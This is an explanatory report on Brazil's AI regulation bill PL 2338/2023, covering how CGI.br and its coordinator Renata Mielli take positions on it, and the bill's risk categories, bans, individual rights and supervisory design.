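# Renata Mielli on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

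## Who Renata Mielli is and what the bill would do

Renata Mielli coordinates the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, from *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil*), where representatives of government, business, civil society and academia discuss internet policy. Since late 2025 the committee has taken public positions on PL 2338/2023, the main bill on artificial intelligence before the Brazilian Congress. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 and has not yet voted on it.

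### Mielli's roles

Mielli chairs the committee's meetings and holds one of the government's seats on it, that of the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI). Both roles appear in the minutes of the committee's first meeting of 2026, CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026). She has held both since at least 31 October 2023, when she testified at a Senate hearing as coordinator of CGI.br. Another speaker there, João Brant of the President's communications secretariat, referred to her as a government colleague from MCTI, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

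Her background is in communication policy. At the same hearing she greeted fellow speakers as people she had worked with for many years on the right to communication and freedom of expression. She still speaks about online platforms. After Meta loosened its moderation rules, she criticised the company at a hearing held by the Attorney General's office and said she was worried that Congress had abandoned the debate on regulation, the news site Congresso em Foco reported.

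She can speak in both roles at a single meeting. In January 2026, while chairing CGI.br's discussion of the AI bill, she told the councillors that her ministry was planning a centre for algorithmic transparency, which was still being debated internally. Her remarks may therefore reflect the ministry's plans, the committee's agenda or her own view, and it is not always clear from the record which.

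### How the committee reaches a position

CGI.br gets its powers from Federal Decree No. 4.829 of 2003. It also cites Article 24 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, as a basis for its role as a forum of several sectors, as in its *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026). Its notes are recommendations, which Congress can ignore.

No sector had a majority among the twenty councillors who attended the January 2026 meeting. Nine held government seats, which include those for ministries, the telecoms regulator, the research council CNPq and a council of state science secretaries. Four councillors represented business, four civil society and two the scientific community. The remaining councillor, Demi Getschko, sits as a recognised internet expert.

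The same minutes describe how a note is prepared. Bia Barbosa, a civil society councillor, asked who had written the draft position on the bill. Mielli and Vinicius Santos, who manages the technical staff, answered that the committee's advisers had, building on sketches from an AI working group that had met only a few times. Before turning to the draft, the councillors heard two outside experts, Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil and Laura Schertel of the teaching and research institute IDP. Two advisers, Juliana Oms and Ramon Costa, then presented their proposals, and the councillors debated them.

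Percival Henriques, from civil society, called for a note in support of the bill. Henrique Faulhaber, from business, praised the bill's decentralised supervision but wanted the committee to look at how companies actually work with AI, so that the law would not restrict innovation too much. A note that emerges from this debate is a collective text, and Mielli may or may not agree with every line of it. She mostly limited herself to chairing the discussion. When Henriques made his proposal, she answered that the note was the next item on the agenda and wrote down his suggestion.

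### The bill in outline

The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the more dangerous ones. Article 13 bans uses that pose an "excessive risk", including systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. Article 14 lists "high-risk" uses, which remain legal but carry extra governance duties. Under Article 12, a system's developer or user can carry out a preliminary assessment before release or use to determine its risk category.

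Most other systems would face few requirements. If a system is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose, its operator must tell people that they are interacting with AI, protect their data and not discriminate against them. CGI.br pointed out in its technical note on the bill that other Brazilian laws already contain the last two duties. The Senate also allowed lighter procedures within the stricter categories. Regulators could give smaller operators special deadlines for explaining a system's decisions (Article 7), set different criteria for small companies and startups (Article 67) and simplify the rules for certain research and public-interest projects (Article 73). CGI.br calls this approach "asymmetric" regulation and supports it, arguing that duties proportionate to risk and size need not hold back innovation.

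The bill would also give people affected by AI systems certain rights, such as the right to an explanation of a decision. A network of regulators, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), would supervise the law, with the data protection agency ANPD as coordinator. A section on copyright covers AI developers' use of protected works. Other measures promote a domestic industry, including public purchases of Brazilian AI systems and environments where companies can test new technology.

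Even people who favour the bill have criticised that last part. At the January 2026 meeting, Schertel agreed with Cristiane Rauen, who represents the ministry of development and industry, that the chapter on promotion was weak. Bioni reported that the Chamber's rapporteur, the deputy who writes the version the others vote on, wanted a stronger chapter to be his contribution to the bill.

### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

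The bill began as a draft law that the Senate requested from a commission of jurists, who delivered it in Senado Federal's *Relatório final* (2022). Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in 2023. A temporary committee had up to 120 days to examine the jurists' work and related proposals, but it took far longer. ABES (2023), the association of Brazilian software companies, objected early on that the bill leaned heavily on the European Union's proposed AI law when European negotiators had not yet settled their own text.

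On 5 December 2024 the temporary committee approved the bill after a deal between government and opposition. They had been fighting over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages to get an agreement, the news site Brasil de Fato reported. The full Senate voted the same day to treat the bill as urgent, although senators said on the floor that they would have liked more time to study it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). By then the bill had attracted almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

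Five days later the Senate passed it in a symbolic vote, which does not record how each member votes. Three senators, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão, spoke against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. If the deputies amend it, it must return to the Senate.

In May the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, as Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* (2025) reported. In an interview for Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025), Canziani promised a more technical debate that would include developers and industry. Under the schedule in Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), Ribeiro had until 25 November 2025 to write his report, and November and December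 were set aside for debate and a committee vote.

The committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, the first only to settle the work plan. Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, classified the speakers at the other 11. The private sector supplied 33.1% of them, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%. But three consecutive hearings in August, on competitiveness and infrastructure, had no civil society speakers. Rodrigues and colleagues also found that speakers still disagreed on basic choices, such as whether to create a new regulator or strengthen existing ones.

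Ribeiro missed the November deadline. On 23 January 2026 Mielli told her fellow councillors that his report had still not come out. Some people at that meeting still expected a vote in February, because the government and the rapporteur wanted to attach Redata, a tax scheme for data centres, to the bill. The temporary measure behind Redata was due to lapse on 25 February. Oms, one of the two advisers, thought the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the AI system on the social network X, might add to the pressure. Cristiano Flôres, a business councillor, did not believe the Chamber would vote before the restrictions of the 2026 election period ended. The bill was postponed again in June 2026 and was still stalled in late November.

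### Mielli's case for a law

No statement by Mielli on the Senate's December 2024 vote has been found. Her fullest public argument about regulating AI is her testimony at a hearing on elections and journalism on 31 October 2023, more than a year before the Senate settled its text. She explained there why she wants rules, but her testimony cannot count as an endorsement of the articles now before the Chamber.

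She began by describing AI systems as statistical tools that extract patterns from large volumes of data. Words such as "intelligence", "learning" and "decisions", she said, mystify these systems and lead users to take the results as neutral and question them less. She said that looking for patterns in the climate can help prevent disasters, but she worried about looking for them in human behaviour, because a campaign can use them to send each voter the message most likely to sway them. Democracy, she argued, depends on people also encountering opinions they do not share.

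She also complained that users do not know how a language model arrives at an answer or which data went into it. She thought that labeling content as AI-made was not enough, and that people should also be told what the content is for, who produced it and who is distributing it.

Mielli asked for "muita cautela" (great caution) with the bill. She argued that legislators should look for principles, because technology changes and a law can soon be out of date. But these principles, she added, must not be so abstract that they have no concrete effect on the harm AI can do. She also wanted the bill's drafters to coordinate with those working on other proposals, since AI affects health, elections and the integrity of information.

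Mielli called for caution, as did two other speakers. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo, said the debate was urgent but Brazil was not ready to settle on a legal framework. Brant thought the bill's general design suited the problem, but he also saw no great hurry. Mielli did not repeat Kaufman's view that the bill was unready.

The minutes paraphrase Mielli's January 2026 remarks, which deal mainly with procedure. She called the debate on regulation important and suggested that CGI.br work out how to make substantive progress on the bill. She told Faulhaber the difficulty was that everyone was discussing the Senate's text, which was public, while the Chamber would inevitably change it in ways nobody yet knew.

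### The committee's notes and the request for time

CGI.br was already following the bill before the Senate vote. In 2024 it made AI one of its priorities for the years to 2027, and on 26 July 2024 its councillors saw a presentation, *PL 2338/2023* (CGI.br, 2024), on the bill's contents and main controversies.

The *Ata da Reunião de 14 de novembro de 2025* (2025) records that CGI.br's first note devoted to the bill came from a meeting Mielli chaired that day. In the *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), the committee backed regulation and asked Congress to keep and strengthen the risk categories and transparency rules. The *Nota Técnica sobre o PL 6.237/2025* then addressed the federal government's companion bill on the supervisory network. In it, the committee described PL 2338 as a starting point that needed adjustments and offered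 to join the new network.

In its note of 23 January 2026, CGI.br asked the Chamber to leave enough time between the publication of Ribeiro's *substitutivo*, a replacement for the Senate's text, and the final floor vote for the different sectors to read the proposal and respond. The idea took shape at that day's meeting, where Mielli asked the two guests whether there would be time to debate a new version at all, and what position the committee could take on changes it had not seen. Schertel suggested that CGI.br ask for the text to come out early enough for a debate, and urged the committee to address the bill's content as well as the procedure.

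The concern had a recent precedent, since the Senate had gone from committee vote to final passage in five days. With Redata about to lapse, the deputies had a reason to move just as fast. But the committee made a modest request. It named no minimum number of days, which leaves the Chamber to decide what is adequate, and in the same note it called a balanced AI law urgent. At the meeting, Barbosa had likewise regretted that the bill had not yet passed, but saw the delay as a chance to improve the committee's contribution.

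By March 2026 CGI.br had also published the technical note, its most detailed contribution. Bioni had told the councillors that Ribeiro was open to suggestions but preferred concrete wording to concepts. The note provides that wording, with amended versions of Articles 12, 13 and 14 that show which words to strike and which to add.

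## Which AI uses are banned or treated as high-risk

The bill classifies AI mainly by what people use it for. The same face-matching software can be an ordinary product when it unlocks a phone but illegal when someone runs it live on a crowd in a public square.

### How the bill sorts systems

Under the bill now before Brazil's National Congress, classifying an AI system's risk starts with the preliminary assessment in Article 12, which is a voluntary self-assessment. Whoever carries it out can ask other companies in the supply chain for information and may receive benefits such as priority in later conformity checks.

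Article 13 bans systems meant to push people into harmful behaviour, exploit their vulnerabilities, predict who will commit a crime or help create child sexual abuse material. It also bans autonomous weapons, some kinds of scoring of citizens by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, which in practice mostly means live face recognition. Several of these bans have limits. For example, Article 1 excludes systems that serve only national defence from the whole law, so the weapons ban would not cover purely military ones.

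Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, including hiring and dismissal, admission to schools and universities, access to essential services, emergency calls, medical diagnosis, assistance to judges, self-driving vehicles and border control. Many of these count as high-risk only under certain conditions. For example, a diagnostic system counts only if it poses a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, and an admissions system only if it is a determining factor in the decision. A closing paragraph exempts any system that does not influence or determine the result, or that performs a narrow procedural task.

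Regulators could add to this list. A new use must meet at least one of the ten criteria in Article 15, such as how reversible the harm is and whether the system significantly affects vulnerable people. Under Article 16, regulators would first have to consult the public and the affected industries, analyse the impact of the new rule and provide a transition period. Sectoral authorities would decide what counts as high-risk in their own fields, and ANPD would publish the combined list. A company that disagrees with the label could petition its sectoral authority. ANPD could also reclassify a system after giving the company a chance to defend itself.

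### What a high-risk label requires

Under Article 18, developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them must document and test them, keep records that let others check the systems' accuracy, and take measures against discriminatory bias. Organisations that use a system must also record how much human supervision went into its results. The article requires only "reasonable efforts", and sectoral authorities can relax or waive some duties.

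Article 25 adds the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's effects on fundamental rights and ways to prevent, reduce or reverse harm. Developers must share it with the sectoral authority. A public body that cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks it finds must stop using the system. People affected by a high-risk system also have the right to an explanation and to human review.

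The lighter procedures for smaller operators and research can apply even to high-risk systems. But Article 67 limits its relief to firms that help develop Brazil's technology industry, and Article 7 takes account of the system's complexity as well as the company's size. In November 2025 CGI.br said such proportionate duties should protect innovation, particularly by small firms, research institutions and newcomers.

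### The innovation argument

At the January 2026 meeting, Mielli defended the committee's technical note. CGI.br's minutes paraphrase her as saying that a note on the bill's substance was essential and that its proposals were specific adjustments and improvements. Some of the proposals go further than that, such as the one to remove every exception to the ban on live face recognition. Mielli did not discuss the risk categories themselves or whether regulation holds back innovation, and no statement by her on either point has been found elsewhere.

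Henrique Faulhaber, the business councillor, thought the subject needed more discussion and the AI working group had done too little. Mielli disagreed, because the full committee had been discussing the bill for a year. Faulhaber also opposed publishing such a detailed note before anyone had seen the Chamber's version, which might not mention such specific uses. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber was still drafting its text in June 2026.

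Some industry groups favor an AI law. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, says the lack of specific legislation leaves companies in legal uncertainty, and it wants clear rules that promote innovation without sacrificing safety or rights. This bill may not provide them. The digital industry chamber camara-e.net, commenting on an earlier draft in its *Nota da Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital* (2024), acknowledged progress but asked for further changes so that the law would not block or constrain innovation. It also wanted Brazilians to keep full access to new technology. The business newspaper Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the Senate's text, if left unchanged, could undermine the predictability it is meant to provide.

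The bill's wording partly supports that warning. A company must judge whether a risk is "significant" or a system "determining", and regulators may later add its product to the list. This uncertainty could matter more than the paperwork to a firm planning an investment over several years. Faulhaber argued that Brazil should take the large AI companies into account when it designs its rules, because they provide the infrastructure on which others build.

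Senator Marcos Pontes, vice-president of the Senate's AI committee, preferred a different method. According to a Senado Federal transcript, he wanted a lean text that would not hinder AI development or use and would protect people through scenario-based risk management, as in civil aviation. This could suit the setting where a system is used better than a list of uses can, but it would leave more to case-by-case judgement, which may not help companies that want to know their duties in advance.

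Supporters of the bill reject the idea that regulation kills innovation. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) call it a fallacy and say the bill aims to encourage responsible innovation. Bruno Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, makes the same argument in *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*. Bioni and Laura Schertel Mendes were the experts who briefed CGI.br in January 2026. At that meeting, Bioni told Faulhaber that the bill already took company size and startups into account, and that regulators would give credit to firms with good internal controls when supervising or punishing them.

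None of this shows what compliance would cost. CGI.br's technical note doesn't estimate the cost of an impact assessment or of the extra duties the committee proposes. The cost would also depend heavily on rules that regulators have yet to write, including how far they simplify procedures for small firms. The claim that the burden is manageable therefore rests on the bill's design, since Brazil has no experience of the law in operation.

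### Making the risk check compulsory

Under Article 12, a company "poderá" (may) carry out the preliminary assessment. CGI.br considers this a contradiction in a risk-based law. It explains that in the 1980s and 1990s, critics came to see detailed, prescriptive regulation as costly and inefficient. Risk-based regulation shifts part of the work and cost to companies, which assess and manage the risks of their own activities. The committee argues that a law that takes this approach cannot also make the assessment optional.

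A company that skips the check would still have the same duties, because a use on the Article 14 list is high-risk whether or not anyone has assessed it, but the company may not realise that those duties apply. The Senate text offers a partial safeguard, since a sectoral authority can request an assessment. Article 25 seems to presuppose the check, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the authority.

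CGI.br would require companies to compare their systems with the legal categories, changing "poderá" (may) to "deverá" (must) and deleting the paragraph that rewards companies for doing this check voluntarily. The check would be short, perhaps using an official template. Regulators would decide when a simplified version is enough, especially for smaller firms and systems with little effect on rights. CGI.br points to the EU's AI Act, which requires a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk to document its reasons and register the system, but not to follow set technical steps.

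Having to fill in even a short form would burden developers of harmless tools. The Senate text's second paragraph addresses this by letting sectoral authorities simplify or waive the check. CGI.br's amended wording does not show what would happen to that paragraph. If it stays, regulators could still exempt trivial systems, and the new duty would be less sweeping than "must" implies.

CGI.br also wants regulators to keep the power to add high-risk uses, so that the law can cover future technology. Bia Barbosa, a civil society councillor, called the open list strategic. The committee accepts that regulators adding uses should follow criteria set in law, give technical reasons, consult the public, analyse the impact and allow companies reasonable time to adapt. These conditions partly address the complaint about unpredictability, although a company still could not know today what regulators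 will add in three years. Content moderation is a special case because Article 77 leaves it to separate legislation.

### Credit scoring

Credit bureaus such as Serasa and SPC Brasil use machine learning to predict how likely people are to pay their debts. CGI.br says the bureaus score the entire population and the results can affect purchases on credit, mortgages, insurance and job applications. Article 14 does not mention credit. Its closest entry, item IV, covers access to private services "considered essential", and it is unclear whether regulators would include credit.

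The committee proposes a new item XIII for credit analyses, scores and rankings in which AI plays a determining part. The table shows what would change for a credit bureau if regulators do not already treat its scoring as high-risk.

| What a bureau would owe under the bill | Senate text | With item XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the use of AI, data protection and non-discrimination | Yes | Yes |
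| The documentation, testing and bias measures in Article 18 | No | Yes |
| An algorithmic impact assessment | Only if ANPD orders one | Yes |
| Explanation and human review on request | No | Yes |

The exemption at the end of Article 14 would remain. A program that only checks whether a loan application is complete would probably qualify, because it performs a narrow procedural task. The model that calculates the credit score would not qualify, even if the bank makes the final decision, because the exemption requires that the system not influence that decision, and influencing it is the purpose of a credit score. A model that supplies one minor factor is harder to classify. The exemption does not cover it, because it influences the score, but its role may not be "determining", as item XIII requires.

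CGI.br cites Serasa's Mosaic model in support of its proposal. The model sorted Brazilians into groups such as "envelhecendo na periferia" (growing old on the urban outskirts) and "Consumidores indisciplinados" (undisciplined consumers). The categories, which the consumer group Idec described in 2017, show how a bureau labelled people, but they are not evidence that anyone lost a loan as a result. The committee also cites research by Kremer and Vilarino, published in a 2022 book, on how postcodes and other location data could bring racial discrimination into scores. Juliana Oms, one of the advisers who presented the proposal, edited the book.

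The committee concedes that generalisations help lenders identify customers likely to default, but it is concerned about people who do not fit the pattern and cannot show it. Marcelo Fornazin, a councillor from the scientific community, added at the January meeting that banks might restrict credit to people on low incomes. An impact assessment could reveal such effects, but item XIII would not stop a bank from refusing a loan.

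Article 13 bans public authorities from using a universal score of people's behaviour or personality to decide their access to goods, services and public policies "in an illegitimate or disproportionate manner". CGI.br would delete the quoted words because it believes no such score can be legitimate.

### The purpose test and sexual deepfakes

Four of the bans in Article 13 apply to AI "com o propósito de" (with the purpose of) causing a listed harm. CGI.br applies this wording to Grok, which was accused in January 2026 of generating nonconsensual sexual images of women and children on a large scale. The committee reasons that Grok would escape the ban because nobody designed it for that purpose. The ban also covers use, so it might apply to a person who sets out to make child abuse images, but Article 1 excludes private, non-commercial use by individuals.

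A paragraph in Article 13 of the Senate's text partly addresses the problem by requiring developers to take measures against such uses of their systems. CGI.br would also let a regulator classify a system as an excessive risk and ban it if the regulator proves in formal proceedings that the developer has repeatedly failed to act.

Another gap is that the existing ban covers sexual material involving children but not adults, although women make up more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), according to a study that CGI.br cites. The committee therefore proposes banning systems meant to create or spread nude or sexual images of people without their express consent. A case like Grok's would require both this ban and penalties for repeated failure, because the ban would apply only to systems meant for that purpose, and the penalties would otherwise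 protect only children.

Children need protection too. In 2025, SaferNet Brasil identified 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims in ten states. This count includes only the cases it found, so it does not show how common the problem is.

Banning an image generator because some people misused it could be too broad, since everyone would lose its many lawful uses. CGI.br's amendment limits this risk by requiring repeated and proven failure and by leaving the regulator a choice, but it does not say how many failures are enough or how effective a developer's safeguards must be.

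Demi Getschko, the committee's internet expert, wanted more attention to the individuals who commit crimes with AI and warned against rushing into technical detail. According to CGI.br's minutes, Mielli answered that she understood the proposals as restrictions on people who break rules when using AI, not on the technology. Her description does not fit the amendment on repeated failure well, because that amendment would let a regulator ban a whole system.

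Mielli also wanted the bill to define deepfakes, which she saw as a chance to alert society to the need for transparency about synthetic content. The technical note does not draft a definition, but it says that deepfakes may need stricter rules than other synthetic content and suggests listing harmful uses, political or otherwise, as high-risk. It also criticizes the bill for applying the duty to label synthetic content only to high-risk systems. Article 19, which contains the duty, does not state that limit, but it is in the section on high-risk systems.

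### Live face recognition

The ban on live biometric identification in public spaces has four exceptions. Police could use it:

- in a criminal investigation, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against a suspect and no other means of proof, if the offence is not a minor one;
- to find victims and missing people, or to respond to a serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety;
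- to catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, if they inform a judge immediately;
- to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants and other court orders.

The bill also requires that each use be strictly necessary and that a public official review the match. CGI.br replies that even exceptions for particular cases would require constant surveillance. To find one wanted person, a camera must scan everyone who passes. To catch a crime in progress, it must already be running, because nobody knows in advance when the crime will happen.

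In December 2025 the security research centre CESeC counted 495 active face recognition projects in public security in Brazil, with 87,154,023 people potentially under surveillance. The figures don't measure how many people these systems have wrongly identified. As evidence of misuse, CGI.br cites Buenos Aires, where a system set up to find about 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on around 10 million people.

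The committee also cites studies of racial and gender bias, including a well-known 2018 study that tested how well commercial software classified gender, a different task from matching faces to a list of wanted people. A 2025 survey by CESeC and the federal public defender's office is more relevant because it found low success rates and arrests of innocent people in Brazilian policing. Before the Senate vote, André Fernandes of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede had also singled out public security as an especially dangerous setting for the technology, Brasil de Fato reported.

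CGI.br also warns that the permitted uses might escape the main high-risk duties because they are not on the high-risk list in Article 14. This is only partly right. The list does not mention live face recognition, but Article 23 requires an algorithmic impact assessment before public authorities use biometric identification.

The committee would strike all four exceptions from Article 13 but let regulators create exceptions for public security, criminal prosecution and missing people after a public consultation and a risk assessment. A specific law would have to govern these exceptions, with human review and an auditable record. Brazil's data protection law already calls for separate legislation on data in public security, but Congress has yet to pass it. Police might therefore have to wait for that law before using the technology, even to search for missing people.

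### Crime prediction

Articles 13 and 14 appear to conflict on crime prediction. Article 13 bans AI that assesses people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit a crime. Item X of Article 14 classifies profiling people to predict an offence as high-risk, and so permits it, in investigations by administrative authorities. An agency could cite item X to defend a system that Article 13 seems to forbid.

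CGI.br would delete the prediction clause from item X, so that the item covers only systems that assess the credibility of evidence. It accepts that AI and large datasets can help investigators, but argues that predicting a person's crimes violates the presumption of innocence, however accurate the software becomes. It also fears a vicious circle in which police watch poor and Black neighbourhoods more closely because of past records, and so produce more records against the people who live there.

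The deletion would remove the contradiction but would not end predictive policing. Item IX would still allow police to search large datasets for patterns of behaviour and profiles, subject to the high-risk duties. The ban in Article 13 also concerns people and groups, so a system that predicts only where and when crimes will happen might fall outside it, even if it leads to more patrols in the neighbourhoods the committee is worried about.

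## What rights people get and who enforces them

A system's risk category would also determine what people can demand from whoever runs it. In the text before Brazil's National Congress, Article 5 lists three rights for people affected by any AI system, and Article 6 adds three more if the system is high-risk.

### Basic rights and high-risk rights

Everyone would have the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. This information would have to be free and easy to understand, with standard icons or symbols. Only systems used solely for cybersecurity or cyberdefence would be exempt. People would also have a right to privacy and data protection, a provision that mostly refers back to Brazil's 2018 data protection law. They would have a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination, and to have discriminatory biases corrected.

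People affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, challenge the result and request a human review. For example, hiring is on the high-risk list, so a job applicant rejected by screening software could ask the company why, dispute the answer and have a person review the application. Under Article 7, the explanation must be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time. If the company refuses, Article 11 lets the applicant complain to the regulator or go to court, alone or as part of a group.

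These rights have limits. Companies can keep commercial and industrial secrets out of an explanation, and the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Article 8 calls for human supervision of high-risk systems, but a company can use other measures if it shows that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 23 also requires public bodies to make explanations and human review easy to obtain when a high-risk system's decision has relevant legal effects.

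Paula Guedes of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede told Brasil de Fato (2024) that the Senate text guaranteed the minimum for safe use of AI, but the Chamber should still consider amendments. A separate bill on AI consumers' rights could establish some of the same rights. It provides for human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination, and the Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

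### Indirect discrimination

Article 4 says indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule, practice or criterion can disadvantage a person or group. For example, a lender's model may have no data on applicants' race but give lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. If most people there are Black, Black applicants will tend to get worse terms, even though nobody programmed the model to treat them differently.

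Ramon Costa, an adviser to CGI.br, told its councillors in January 2026 that most discrimination in automated AI processes is indirect and does not depend on the developer's intentions, according to the meeting's minutes. He added that whether the bill would keep its definition of indirect discrimination was still under debate. In its technical note, CGI.br calls the definition fundamental because AI systems have unforeseen effects. Without it, a lender could more easily defend its model by pointing out that the model never used race.

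The requirement that the neutral criterion itself be "abusive or unlawful" may weaken the definition. The lender could argue that postcodes are a legitimate criterion because they help predict default, and a regulator or court would have to decide.

Indirect discrimination is also hard to prove, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and the pattern appears only when someone compares many. An explanation might reveal that the applicant's postcode affected the decision without showing which groups this hurt. Group lawsuits and impact assessments are better suited to finding these patterns. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil told the councillors that public scrutiny of algorithmic impacts was needed to reduce the information gap between companies and the public. But the bill automatically requires impact assessments only for high-risk systems, while its ban on discrimination covers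 all AI systems.

### How Mielli and the committee defend the bill

In its November 2025 note, CGI.br argued that AI systems are not neutral, because people make them, and that transparency and explanation help identify biases that could violate rights, especially those of vulnerable groups. Mielli complained in 2023 that users do not know how a language model arrives at an answer. The right to an explanation would only partly address this, since it would cover a chatbot's reply only if someone was using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

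No statement by Mielli on the individual rights in Articles 5 and 6 has been found, but she has defended the bill's overall balance. At the November meeting, Alexandre Freire, who represents the telecoms regulator Anatel, warned that such a detailed law could inhibit innovation and drive away investment. According to CGI.br's minutes, Mielli replied as her ministry's representative that the government supported the bill, that it balanced human rights, risk analysis and incentives to innovate, and that it should pass. She argued that regulation creates legal certainty and that the bill is part of a wider set of policies that includes the Brazilian AI plan, with its R$23 billion in public and private investment.

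The investment does not fully address Freire's concern, because money for AI projects does not make the rules lighter. Cristiane Rauen, from the ministry of development and industry, shared part of that concern. She said Brazil is vulnerable in the global AI supply chain and that heavy rules imposed in advance could raise barriers for Brazilian companies.

As coordinator, Mielli was more cautious. She stressed at the same meeting that the committee's note supported national regulation of AI but did not endorse the bill, which left the committee free to judge the Chamber's version later. In February 2026 she again said that regulation did not hinder technological development, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 27 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026). The councillors were discussing a proposal by Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, to apply the bans in Article 13 only to the use of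 AI systems, not their development. Mielli opposed it because it might suggest that CGI.br defended building systems for unlawful purposes.

### Who would supervise AI

The bill would divide AI regulation among several regulators. ANPD would coordinate the SIA and issue general guidance, while existing regulators would set the technical rules for their own fields. The definition of the SIA rules out any hierarchy between them. In fields without a regulator, a residual regulator would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish. CGI.br's councillors understood this regulator to be ANPD. Anatel would therefore supervise a telecoms company's AI, while ANPD would probably supervise a general-purpose image generator.

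CGI.br supports this design because it accounts for differences between sectors. It welcomes ANPD as coordinator because the agency already enforces the data protection law and the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that protects children online. Bianca Kremer, a civil society councillor, said a decentralised model corrects problems seen in the EU's AI Act, although the minutes do not record which ones. Mielli, speaking for her ministry, argued that a strong role for sectoral agencies avoids disproportionate remedies. A regulator that knows an industry should be better at telling serious risks from minor ones.

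The drawback is that regulators' work may overlap. Anatel could examine a telecoms company's customer service system as a telecoms matter, and ANPD could examine it for its use of personal data. Risk classification has a similar problem. Article 12 lets ANPD reclassify a system in collaboration with sectoral authorities, but Article 16 gives those authorities the leading role on technical questions in their fields. Neither article covers what happens if ANPD and a sectoral authority disagree.

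Freire raised the risk of overlap in November and, acknowledging that he represented Anatel, asked for firmer wording on the legal powers of sectoral authorities. The councillors accepted his text, so the committee's note now includes a request that the SIA respect those powers and ensure proportionate rules for fields without a regulator. This did not change the bill, where the risk of overlap remains.

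Some speakers at the Chamber hearings that Rodrigues and colleagues studied preferred a new regulator to ANPD, which would have to take on AI in addition to data protection and children's safety online. The November minutes record no councillor objecting to ANPD's added role. In a separate discussion of cybersecurity, however, Percival Henriques, from civil society, warned against giving an existing agency new duties that could compromise its original mission. Mielli personally thought that any public body could receive new powers if it also got an adequate structure. By that standard, ANPD's suitability depends on its staff and budget as well as its legal mandate.

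### The government's companion bill

The supervisory network may have a legal flaw because PL 2338 came from a senator, and Brazil's Constitution reserves for the president certain bills that create or reorganise bodies of the federal executive. Brazilian lawyers call this a *vício de iniciativa*, a defect in who proposed the law, and a court could strike down the affected articles. To avoid this, the government sent Congress PL 6.237/2025 with a presidential message dated 8 December 2025, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) from the lawyers' institute IAB.

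The companion bill, PL 6.237, would also place a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) above ANPD, the highest authority under PL 2338. The council would consist of ANPD and five ministries. ANPD would still issue general rules and act as residual regulator. The council could link AI rules more closely to industrial policy. But the president can dismiss ministers at will, whereas PL 2338 requires the coordinating authority to have technical and decision-making autonomy. That autonomy could matter most when the government uses AI, for example in policing.

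CGI.br has not chosen between the two arrangements. It praised ANPD's role as coordinator in November and again in its technical note on PL 2338, but it did not object to the ministerial council in its note on the companion bill (CGI.br, 2026). There it welcomed both proposals as diverse and collaborative, and argued mainly for its own seat on the AI regulation and innovation committee (CRIA).

Both bills provide for an advisory body called CRIA, although its full name differs between them. According to CGI.br, its members would represent civil society, industry and people affected by AI, while a separate committee, CECIA, would consist of scientists and other experts. Both bodies would contribute to AI policy, suggest actions to regulators, organise debates, inform the public and give advice. CRIA would have no power to punish anyone, but it could still be influential because, under Article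 25 of PL 2338, ANPD would base its general criteria for impact assessments on CRIA's guidelines.

The committee argues that it should have a seat on CRIA because its own work matches CRIA's tasks. Its research centre, Cetic.br, collects statistics on the use of technology, including AI, and the Brazilian AI Observatory, run by its executive arm NIC.br, is part of the federal AI plan. The committee also organises public forums and training, and has a place on the national data protection council. According to CGI.br's minutes, Mielli called the seat especially important in January 2026 and suggested arguing for it more explicitly, perhaps at the start of the note. Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, agreed.

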